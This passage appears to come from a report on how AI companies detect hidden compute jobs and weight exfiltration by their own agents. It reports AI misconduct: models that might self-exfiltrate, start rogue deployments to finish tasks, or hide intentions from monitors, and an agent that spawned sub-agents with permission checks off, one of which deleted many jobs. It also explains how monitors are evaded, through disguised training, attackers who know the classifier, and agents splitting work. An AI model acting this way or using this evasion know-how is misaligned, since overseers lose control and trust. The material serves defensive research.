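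In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) address regulatory thresholds rather than unauthorized use. Some laws apply only to models whose development passes a threshold of cost or compute, which gives developers a reason to count as little as possible. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles to prevent this and leave the concrete standards to future work. Under these principles, developers should count all the compute a project used, including abandoned attempts. They may estimate where exact figures are unavailable, but they should produce an itemized, auditable report that justifies each estimate and exemption. The principles also call for separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that each can be used to check the other for error or fraud.

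Most of this would suit an internal ledger, but the exemptions would not. Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the law doesn't discourage safety research. In a ledger meant to find hidden jobs, this exemption would leave a whole category of jobs unchecked. The only public guidelines they knew of, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also let developers exclude repeated calculations and discarded branches of development, even though both use accelerators.

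### Messy clusters

Real research clusters are messier than the example. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examined 7,399 jobs on one GPU cluster. About 34% ran until they hit the time limit their users had requested. For about 80%, the requested time was too long or too short by a large factor. Jobs that never used their GPUs took up 2.82% of the reserved GPU time, and most of that time belonged to jobs lasting more than eight hours. A security team that expected orderly usage would see anomalies almost everywhere. Agents that submit experiments day and night would probably make usage even harder to predict.

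For reconciliation, the ledger records the hours a job actually took and the company asks who approved them, so nobody has to predict usage. A training run that lasts three times as long as planned still has an owner, and so does a job that sits idle all night. Messy records cause more trouble, for example when researchers reuse old project names or engineers borrow a few servers to track down a fault. Each case leaves an unexplained entry that somebody has to investigate. If nearly all of these entries are harmless, staff will start to accept them without checking. Matching jobs with approvals automatically would reduce the number of unexplained entries, and a workload classifier might help staff decide which to examine first.

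Scarcity also helps, because accelerators are expensive and researchers wait in line for them. A researcher whose experiment is stuck has a good reason to ask who is using the machines, and managers have a similar reason to ask what their budget paid for. Anthropic rates this informal attention as weak protection, which seems right. People waiting for machines mainly want the machines, and a plausible project name may be enough to satisfy them. The long idle jobs in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* suggest that this attention does not always prevent waste, although competition for chips may be fiercer at a leading AI company. The ledger helps by giving a suspicious colleague something to check the project name against.

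### Quotas and approval at launch

A ledger reveals a hidden job only after the job has used the compute, so quotas are needed to limit the loss in advance. The scheduler keeps a running total of each account's use and refuses any job that would exceed the account's quota. If the company gives agents their own accounts, it can give an agent a much lower quota than the employee the agent works for. An agent with a quota of 100 accelerator-hours a day can get no more than that through the scheduler, even if nobody understands what its jobs are for.

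The scheduler could also refuse jobs that lack a recorded approval, which can name an owner, a purpose, a maximum number of accelerator-hours and an expiry date. The ledger needs this record anyway to match jobs against. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows only tested, signed code near the most capable models' weights. This is close to launch approval, but a company that also wanted to prevent extra runs of approved code would have to approve each launch.

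A person who has to approve hundreds of small experiments a day will soon stop reading the requests, so a sensible compromise is to let agents run small jobs within a fixed allowance and require a person's approval for large ones. The limits would still be hard to set. If users misjudge running times as badly as they did in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, strict limits will cut off a lot of legitimate work, while generous ones will leave spare hours that an agent could use for something else. Quotas and approvals also cover only the jobs that pass through the scheduler, so the company would still need to compare the scheduler's log with the device counters.

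### Limits on outbound data

A company can account for outbound data in much the same way. It measures everything that leaves a protected network, subtracts approved flows, such as answers to customers and backups, and investigates the rest. Setting this up can be useful in itself. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which announced the company's "preliminary" egress limits, reports that introducing them forced the company to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, and that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

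An egress limit does for data what a quota does for compute. One division gives the time it buys:

shortest time to copy the weights out = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, copying out a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model would take ten days. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that such a limit could hold even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers that run the model. IAPS adds that a person could memorize an algorithm or an idea, or pass it on in conversation, but could not do so with terabytes of weights.

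The limit on outbound data is also simple enough to build in hardware. Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing cables so that several independent devices can each count the data, and using cables that physically cannot carry data faster than a set rate. Anthropic says it aims to lower its limits until it is very difficult to steal weights before the company detects the theft.

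A company cannot set the limit below the amount of data it legitimately has to send. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about research by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives a rough estimate for a large provider. If customers receive 1 terabyte of text a day and the model is also 1 terabyte, the whole model could leave in one day under a limit set at that level. A reader of the post thought both figures could be anywhere from 1 to 10 terabytes, which would put the time between 2.4 hours and ten days. The limit also has to leave room for busy periods, which shortens the time further.

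The company could also compress answers before they leave the protected network and then lower the limit on outbound data. Because text compresses much better than model weights do, the post estimates that this would lengthen the time needed to send the weights out from one day to five, or to ten with compression models adapted to each subject. Thiergart and colleagues would keep more of the work inside the protected network, for example by removing a model's reasoning from its answers and sending out only combined results. They would move larger transfers on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and they call for other controls where this isn't true.

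An AI company may find it easier to limit outbound data from its own agents than from the service it provides to customers, because most of what an agent writes during research never has to leave the company. Redwood Research proposes placing researchers' systems beside the servers that run the model and limiting what leaves the combined site. That limit could be much stricter than one that has to allow for millions of customers.

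Upload limits protect small files much less. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of an adapter, a small add-on that specializes a model for some task. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, uploading a 100-megabyte adapter could take just 2.4 hours. Upload limits also don't stop unmonitored use of a model inside the data center, as Redwood Research acknowledges. The post's author, who disclaims expertise in security, gave a roughly 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent the theft of weights by anyone who didn't get past the data center's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense.

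### Checking outputs for hidden data

Some outbound traffic has to continue, and an attacker who controlled an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) present a method for checking a model's answers for such hidden data. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without it. They estimate that this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. They point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

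Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, present a method for deciding when to raise an alarm. It combines weak evidence from many answers and keeps the chance of any false alarm below a chosen level, however long the monitoring continues. They conclude that verification can limit this channel but "cannot remove it", since an inference server has to send answers. A leak slow enough to escape detection might take far too long to carry a model's weights, but it could still carry a small secret such as a password.

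## Experiments on recognizing workloads and misbehaving agents

A ledger can show that a job has an owner and an approval, but not whether the job matches its label. Researchers have tried to check this by inferring the kind of computation from physical measurements, or by comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task. Their experiments measured error rates, which the design studies could not do. The rates look good on small test systems, but they would produce too many errors on a cluster that runs thousands of jobs a day.

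### Supercomputers and cryptocurrency

Operators of shared supercomputers dealt with stolen compute well before AI agents existed. In 2014, researchers used a supercomputer belonging to the US National Science Foundation to mine cryptocurrency. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, cite that case as a reason for checking what users actually run. They attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 servers and ran 12 benchmark programs 50 times each. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to recognize each program from its power draw. At best, 97% of the identifications were correct and the method found 95% of the runs it was looking for, even with other programs running on the same rack. They did not test users who were trying to hide what they ran.

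*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to detect cryptomining from the characteristic patterns that mining algorithms leave in a processor's hardware performance counters, which tally low-level events. Because the method targets the algorithms, it isn't limited to one currency.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data from 3,430 labeled AI jobs on a working cluster and asked other researchers to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was training, using seven readings from its accelerators. Their own random forests reached 93% accuracy with a minute of data from the middle of a job, but at most 83% with the first minute. They suspect that all jobs look much alike while they are still loading data. A company trying to stop a mislabeled job at launch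 would face the same difficulty.

Cryptocurrency mining is an unusually easy case. Hardly anyone has permission to mine on a scientific cluster, so recognizing the type of work is enough to show that something is wrong. Inside an AI company, the jobs an agent might hide are the same types that everyone else runs.

### Telling training from inference

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes the most extensive public test of workload classification on modern accelerators. The researchers carried out 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200 and spanning four generations from Ampere to Blackwell. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulation, video rendering, mining and idle chips. Collecting the data took about 117 GPU-hours.

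A program read nine values once a second from NVIDIA's standard monitoring library: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the machine. Collecting these readings does not slow the job down, and they contain none of its code, data or weights. The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and trained a random forest to identify which windows came from a training run.

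Training is recognizable because it uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text and repeats in a regular cycle. After each forward pass, which produces an answer, a training program makes a backward pass to work out how every weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which accounts for the extra energy.

A simple threshold on the amount of calculation per byte of memory traffic would not be enough to identify training. The researchers tried 286 configurations of other work on one chip, and about 35% fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore also relies on how the readings change over time.

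The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognized 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. No run had windows in both the classifier's training data and its test data, so the classifier could not score well just by remembering a run. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

The researchers also tested the classifier on unfamiliar hardware by training it on eight of the nine chip models and testing it on the one left out. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% for the B200. This is encouraging for a company about to install a new generation of chips. But many of the same programs ran on several chips, so the result is stronger evidence about new hardware than about new kinds of work. A classifier trained on only one chip model did worse, often scoring below 50% when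 trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data-center chip.

### When somebody disguises the work

In five rounds, the researchers disguised training as something else and then retrained the classifier on the disguises. They tried 20 families of disguise in 421 runs. The classifier caught every case from families it had been trained on. In a more realistic test, on families missing from its training data, average detection was 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises built with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Detection stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families. It was highest for disguised training spread over several accelerators, at 99.6% or more.

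When the evader knew the classifier's details, detection fell as low as 6% before retraining. After the researchers retrained the classifier on other attacks of this type, it caught between 43% and 87% of the unfamiliar ones. They describe an evader with this knowledge as a disaster scenario for a regulator, because the evader would first have to steal the classifier. Agents inside an AI company could get this knowledge much more easily, since they may work on the monitoring code. A company would have to keep the classifier and its training data away from the monitored agents.

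All these results also assume that nobody tampers with the readings as they pass through the host's software. The researchers say that a deployed system would need three protections rooted in hardware: a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors, a signature on the readings, and proof that the monitoring program itself is unaltered. They built none of these.

An external sensor avoids part of the problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports an experiment in which a probe clamped around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 measured the current without relying on the computer. The experiment used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier using these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Weight updates during training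 were especially easy to recognize.

The same researchers tested the classifier on four disguises, each time leaving the tested disguise out of its training data. The classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. An agent that is only trying to finish its task faster therefore has little reason to use them, so the results for undisguised work may better indicate how well the classifier would catch the most ordinary kind of overreach.

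An AI company that owns its data center could have its technicians install these probes, whereas a regulator would need access to someone else's building. The company would need many probes, because the experiments used one per accelerator and nobody has shown how well a probe works when it covers several.

### Checking work against a declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a chip is running declared work rather than whether it is training a model, which is closer to what an AI company wants to know. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted the monitor only to recordings of declared work, which consisted of an idle chip and a small language model answering requests. The monitor raises an alarm when the current stops resembling those recordings, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

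On a day of recordings that Kimpson had set aside for testing, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half hour of inference, but that is too short a time to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

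The monitor depends on accurate recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of the recordings, the monitor flagged that work almost continuously, which somebody would notice. Other errors in the recordings were more dangerous, because the monitor missed all 188 episodes without flagging declared work. Kimpson recommends regularly testing a monitor with work that it should flag, and warns that even this can miss some failures. Recordings also become less reliable over time. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

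A declaration is easy to write for a machine that serves one model all day. It is harder on a research cluster, where every new experiment may be a new kind of work that somebody has to record before the monitor can accept it. Kimpson tested one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and did not measure how the effort grows as the list of declared work gets longer.

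### AEGIS and the behavior of agents

Power readings don't show which files an agent opened or where it sent data. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that compares what an agent does on a scientific cluster with what its task requires. The concern is hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a data file or a tool's output. Ordinary access control doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because its login and permissions are valid.

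AEGIS works in four steps:

1. Before the job starts, somebody writes a profile of what the agent may do. It covers the files the agent may read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, limits on time, memory and outgoing data, and any sharing with other agents. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the task. AEGIS signs it and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, a widely used scheduler.
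2. On each server, a small program inside the operating system records when the agent opens files, reads and writes data, connects to the network or starts other programs. It signs a report and sends it off once a second.
3. A central verifier compares the reports with the profile and with the reports on other agents.
4. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow its job, remove its access to shared files, suspend the job, or end it and cancel the agent's credentials, depending on how serious the violation is. It gives these orders through Slurm.

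Li and colleagues tested the monitoring on one server with a 256-core processor. They staged four classes of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all 12 attempts in the first report after the attack. The median delay was half a second, mainly because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. The median amount of data the agent had sent out by then ranged from 50 to 519 bytes across the four classes, which is enough to contain a password but tiny compared with a model's weights.

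They then replayed the four attacks in a simulated environment to compare AEGIS with other defenses. Network monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, each caught two of the four. A system that analyzed each agent's behavior separately caught none.

In the attack most relevant to a company with many agents, several agents cooperated. Each agent's behavior looked plausible by itself, and the verifier found the connection only by comparing what one agent had written with what another had read. When the researchers switched this comparison off in the simulation, AEGIS missed the attack. Monitoring each agent separately, however closely, could therefore miss unauthorized work that agents divide among themselves. The comparison will also detect a lot of legitimate cooperation, so the profiles have to specify which agents may share data.

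The verifier used less than 0.055% of the server's processor time. Recording the agent's activity added more overhead. In a worst-case test that only opened or read files, it increased the running time by 24% to 28%. In the simulation, which used a more typical mixed workload, the overhead was 1.1% for ten agents and 4.0% for 500.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows containing 42 actions. Some of the workflows were deliberately close to the limits, including one in which an agent used almost its whole allowance of outgoing data. But with only 42 actions, a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7% would still be consistent with seeing no false alarms, if each action were an independent trial.

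Li and colleagues call their method "behavioral attestation", a term easily confused with the hardware attestation of firmware and software. AEGIS signs its reports, but the signature only confirms which program sent them. The reports' accuracy depends on the operating system, and the researchers assume that the system's core, the recording program and the scheduler are trustworthy. The design does not protect against an agent with full administrator rights on the server. Hardware attestation could help by showing that the server started with the correct operating system and recording program.

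| Method | What it observes | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Firmware and software loaded at startup | The chip's root of trust and the list of approved software |
| Telemetry classifier | Readings from sensors in the accelerator | Host software that reads and forwards them |
| Current probe | Current in the accelerator's power cables | The probe, the recordings of approved work (for Kimpson's check) and the computer that analyzes the signal |
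| AEGIS | File, network and program activity | The operating system, the recording program, the verifier and the scheduler |

### False alarms on a busy cluster

A small error rate can produce many false alarms when almost every job is legitimate. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) reports that users submitted an average of 7,200 jobs a day to one of Meta's research clusters, which had about 16,000 accelerators, and 4,400 a day to another half that size. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi et al., 2025) reports more than 28,000 training jobs in a week on one ByteDance cluster, or about 4,000 a day.

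Suppose that a company runs 7,200 jobs a day and that one of them is hidden. A monitor catches 98.9% of hidden jobs and wrongly flags 3.06% of legitimate ones, the same percentages as the telemetry classifier achieved for its windows. On an average day:

false alarms = 7,199 × 0.0306 ≈ 220

chance that an alarm is real = 0.989 ÷ (0.989 + 220) ≈ 0.45%

The security team would have to look into more than 220 alarms to find one hidden job. At 15 minutes each, that is 55 hours of work every day, enough to keep seven people busy full time. The result depends mostly on the false-alarm rate:

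| Legitimate jobs wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 220 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 72 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 0.7 | 58% |

If hidden jobs turned up once a month instead of once a day, the chances in the last column would be far lower still.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that because computer break-ins are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector's false-alarm rate is very low. In his example, a small office's computers produced a million log records a day, and 20 of them came from real intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He thought a security officer who kept finding nothing would soon learn to ignore the alarms altogether.

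The same effect can make a study's reported precision misleading. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier labeled as training were training, but 62% of the runs in the collection were training runs. With one hidden job among 7,200, a classifier with nearly the same error rates would be right in fewer than one of every 200 alarms.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because the researchers measured errors in 30-second windows, not whole jobs. An hour-long job contains 120 windows. If one flagged window were enough for an alarm and the errors were independent, the monitor would flag about 98% of legitimate hour-long jobs. Real errors probably cluster in a few unusual jobs, and a company can require several suspicious windows before it raises an alarm. Kimpson's monitor, for example, raises one only when three out of five consecutive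 windows look wrong. The classifier also made no mistakes on undisguised runs in some of the tests. However, research clusters run many new programs, and the classifier's average accuracy on undisguised programs it had never seen was 97.6%.

Companies can reduce the number of alarms by raising the threshold, but they would then miss more hidden jobs. They could also run the classifier only on jobs that compute accounting can't match to an approval. If there were 50 such jobs a day, a 3% error rate would add only one or two false alarms a day. That would be manageable, but the classifier would miss any hidden job that somebody had filed under a valid approval.

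### Recognizing work and recognizing permission

Even a perfect classifier could not distinguish an approved evaluation from a private copy of the same model that an agent runs to get around a rate limit, because both are inference. Kimpson's monitor would also accept both, since the private copy does the kind of work the company declared. The two jobs might draw slightly different amounts of power because they answer different requests, but that difference would not show which job was authorized. Neither method would detect a rogue client of an approved service, because the client only adds more inference.

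AEGIS comes closer to checking permission because each agent has a profile, written in advance, of what it may do. An agent that starts an inference server it isn't permitted to run would violate its profile. If the agent's task includes running experiments, however, the profile has to allow training and inference jobs, and an unnecessary extra run might satisfy every rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action the profile fails to cover does not count as a violation, and they recommend human review of profiles for high-security uses. A narrow profile catches more misuse, but it also interrupts agents that change direction for good reasons, as often happens in research.

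Workload classification is therefore most useful where the type of work alone is enough to tell whether a job is authorized. For example, a company could reserve some clusters for serving models and forbid training on them. If the classifier detected training there, that would be a serious warning, whoever had started the job. On a research cluster, the classifier can mainly check whether a job matches its label.

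None of these experiments took place on a frontier company's cluster. The telemetry study used single machines with at most eight accelerators, and the largest model it trained had 70 billion parameters. It did not include a service answering many users at once, which is one of the main uses of an AI company's accelerators. Kimpson used one accelerator, and the tests of AEGIS on real hardware used one server and did not measure accelerator use. Li and colleagues also assume that the agent's model runs at an outside provider, whereas an AI company's agents usually call a model in its own data center.

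The researchers also staged all of the misconduct themselves. Nobody has published an experiment in which an AI agent with real research duties was free to start jobs while a monitor tried to identify the unapproved ones. To show whether a monitor can tell if a job is permitted, such an experiment would have to include unapproved runs of approved programs and count the legitimate jobs the monitor interrupted.

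## What AI companies and outside reviewers report

In the experiments described so far, researchers used small test systems and acted as the misbehaving agent themselves. AI companies' risk reports cover real clusters and agents doing real work, but each company decides what to measure, evaluates its own safeguards and redacts some passages before publication. Outside reviewers partly make up for this because companies let them read some of the redacted text.

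Anthropic's reports began in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. They judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing severe risks, now requires a report every three to six months. Among unreleased models, the reports must cover at least those that Anthropic deploys internally for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", according to the rule quoted in a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*. The post accuses Anthropic of not publishing a discussion of Mythos when the policy required one.

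### How Anthropic grades its safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed separately how likely Claude Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely the company's monitoring and security were to stop it. For each pathway to harm, the company lists "mitigating factors", which are reasons to expect that the pathway will not lead to a disaster. It rates each factor strong, moderate or weak, without numbers, according to how much the factor adds to its overall confidence. A weak rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a safeguard often fails.

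In February, Anthropic also rated how many misaligned actions each pathway would take and how difficult they would be. It thought self-exfiltration would take only a few difficult actions, and that a persistent rogue internal deployment would take more actions because the model would have to keep working for a long time without being detected.

The two reports rate these pathways as follows:

| Pathway and mitigating factor | February (Claude Opus 4.6) | April (Mythos Preview) |
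|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration: the model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration: monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Weak |
| Self-exfiltration: limited damage even if it succeeds | Moderate | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration: security of the weights | Weak | Weak (combined with other measures) |
| Self-exfiltration: the model could not easily support itself outside | Weak | Not listed |
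| Rogue deployment: the model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Weak |
| Rogue deployment: the model is unlikely to use it for harm | Not listed | Moderate |
| Rogue deployment: monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak |
| Rogue deployment: broad-based compute-use monitoring | Weak | Weak |

Two ratings fell and none rose. In February, Anthropic thought that Opus 4.6 would visibly fail at self-exfiltration much more often than succeed. In April, it wrote only that Mythos Preview would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt. Anthropic had also found that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning, which the monitors read.

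The other rating fell because Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might start a rogue deployment just to finish a task. Anthropic then added a factor stating that it had no evidence the model would use such a deployment to cause harm. This is now the only moderate factor for rogue deployments, and it applies only after one exists. Anthropic's case therefore depends more on what the model would do with a rogue deployment than on the company's ability to prevent or find it.

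The rest of the two reports shows the same shift. Anthropic rated three factors strong in February and none in April. Each of the three was a judgment that the model was unlikely to attempt a certain kind of harm. Anthropic's overall risk assessment went from "very low but not negligible" to "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### What compute-use monitoring consists of

In both reports, "broad-based compute-use monitoring" means only the informal attention of employees described earlier. Anthropic doesn't mention a compute ledger, a workload classifier or attestation. It may have such tools, but its published case doesn't depend on them. A ledger like the one described earlier would replace chance observation with a routine check. That could justify a higher rating for finding complete rogue copies, though not for finding rogue clients.

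Anthropic argues that a long-running rogue deployment would have to evade future safeguards as well as current ones, and would risk exposure each time it tried to get around a new one. A daily ledger would add more chances to detect it. The main remaining danger is a deployment that does damage soon after it starts, such as by copying out weights.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give imperfect monitors several chances to catch it. The supporting calculation assumes that a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks independently with probability *p* on each:

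P(exactly one attack) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability that the model attacks exactly once is highest when p = 1/n. With many opportunities, this maximum approaches 1/e, or about 37%, so even in this worst case there is about a 63% chance that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice.

But the 63% combines a 37% chance of no attack with only a 26% chance of two or more. If a model with this attack rate attacks at all, it attacks just once about 58% of the time. Anthropic replies that a model is unlikely to have exactly this rate, and one that attacked more often would give the monitors more chances to catch it. The argument is less reassuring for rogue deployments than for most other pathways because even one successful launch could have serious consequences, as Anthropic acknowledges.

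### Controls on the weights

Anthropic lists ten notable controls on model weights. Five have already come up: egress limits, two-party approval, hourly sign-in for privileged cloud accounts, separation between networks, and rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved locations. The other five are:

- Employee devices run only software that the company has approved.
- Employees sign in with physical security keys, which resist fake login pages.
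- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can sign in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud policies block anyone from saving weights outside the company's protected storage.
- A central system collects logs and searches them for anomalies.

Several of these controls are designed to stop an outsider with a stolen password, who would lack the right device, key or location. They do much less against an agent already running on an approved machine inside the network. Egress limits, storage restrictions and two-party approval are more relevant because they can block an action even when the request comes from such a machine. The list doesn't include accelerator attestation or confidential computing.

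Anthropic designed the program to withstand unsophisticated insiders and most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover states with advanced capabilities, such as the ability to exploit previously unknown software flaws. It also does not cover sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

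The definition depends on access, not skill or intent, so an agent with that access would fit it if Anthropic counted agents as insiders. In February, the company expected that, without further safeguards, it would not give Opus 4.6 more permissions than a single insider would have. By April, it was occasionally giving Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access. If an agent had access to the weights, Anthropic would be relying on a program that it doesn't claim can stop a human with the same access.

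*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, found the same ten controls and exclusions in the company's next report. Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic stated that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could yet withstand the excluded attackers. It expects defending against them to get harder, partly because new compute comes from cloud providers whose security varies.

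### The August report

Anthropic published that report on August 14, 2026. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2 as of July 15. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company was using both models heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Because customers can't use Model 2, the public depends on Anthropic and its reviewers to learn how the model behaves.

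Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The main reason, according to the security blog, was an outside cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the internet. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating as a precaution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would be inclined to call the risk "medium".

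The August report breaks the risk down more formally than the earlier ones. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that goes unmitigated

Compute controls mainly reduce the last quantity, by exposing or stopping a deployment before it does damage. Mowshowitz accepts that the equation is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it.

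Anthropic treats rogue deployment and self-exfiltration as the most likely routes to irreversible harm from internal use, but argues that it would probably catch either one and limit the damage. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop future self-exfiltration, and he sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm. He also suspects that the definition of a persistent rogue deployment makes detection look easier than it is. This suspicion has some merit, since the definition requires a deployment to run for days and do meaningful work, which leaves more time to notice it.

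Anthropic now reviews a model before employees use it widely. These reviews are much shorter than those before a public release, and most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 on a limited basis, in places with better controls. Starting small is also a sensible precaution against unauthorized use of compute, because it is easier to account for every job on a few well-controlled machines than on the whole cluster.

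Anthropic also plans to reach a goal it calls "eyes on everything" before its models can automate much of AI research. It would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behavior from employees or models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is still some way from completing the set of measures that includes this goal. Scheduler logs and device counters would fit well in this collection. If models search the logs, the company needs to make sure that the agents being monitored cannot change the logs or the search.

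### Unmonitored agents on a sensitive cluster

One incident in the August report shows how incomplete a company's monitoring can be. According to the security blog, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging this employee's use of AI nor monitoring it automatically.

Because of outdated instructions, the agent started several sub-agents to handle parts of a task, with their permission checks switched off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs. The company learned of the sub-agents only because of the deletions.

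Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. It can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. The company has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Better compute records would have helped with part of the investigation, since a scheduler log could show which jobs ended early and whose credential was used to end them, even if nobody had recorded the agent's conversation. Attestation would probably have shown nothing unusual, because the agents seem to have used approved machines and valid access. Neither could establish whether the agent had made an honest mistake, which was the question Anthropic was left with.

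The incident also supports the weak rating for informal attention. People notice when their computing jobs disappear, but an extra job on idle machines doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a company that relies on complaints will find destructive accidents sooner than hidden jobs.

Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It is also building controls on internal inference to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would apply where requests reach a model, so they might also obstruct a rogue client, which a compute ledger would miss. An agent could still avoid them by running its own copy of a model on separate machines.

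In a post about how it contains its models, Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company believes that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but it acknowledges that the damage one failure could do keeps growing.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the 2025 pilot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and other materials. The public version is nearly identical to the part of the February report that covers sabotage. METR found that the Opus 4.6 report generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. This kind of review can test a company's argument, but it starts from questions the company chose.

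METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. All four took part in the pilot, which examined whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how employees used them. It drew on different evidence for each part of its assessment:

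- To judge what agents could do, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
- To judge what agents might try, it examined incidents from public reports, incidents that the companies had disclosed privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behavior.
- To judge whether safeguards would stop them, it collected information about the companies' monitoring. One of its researchers also tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company.

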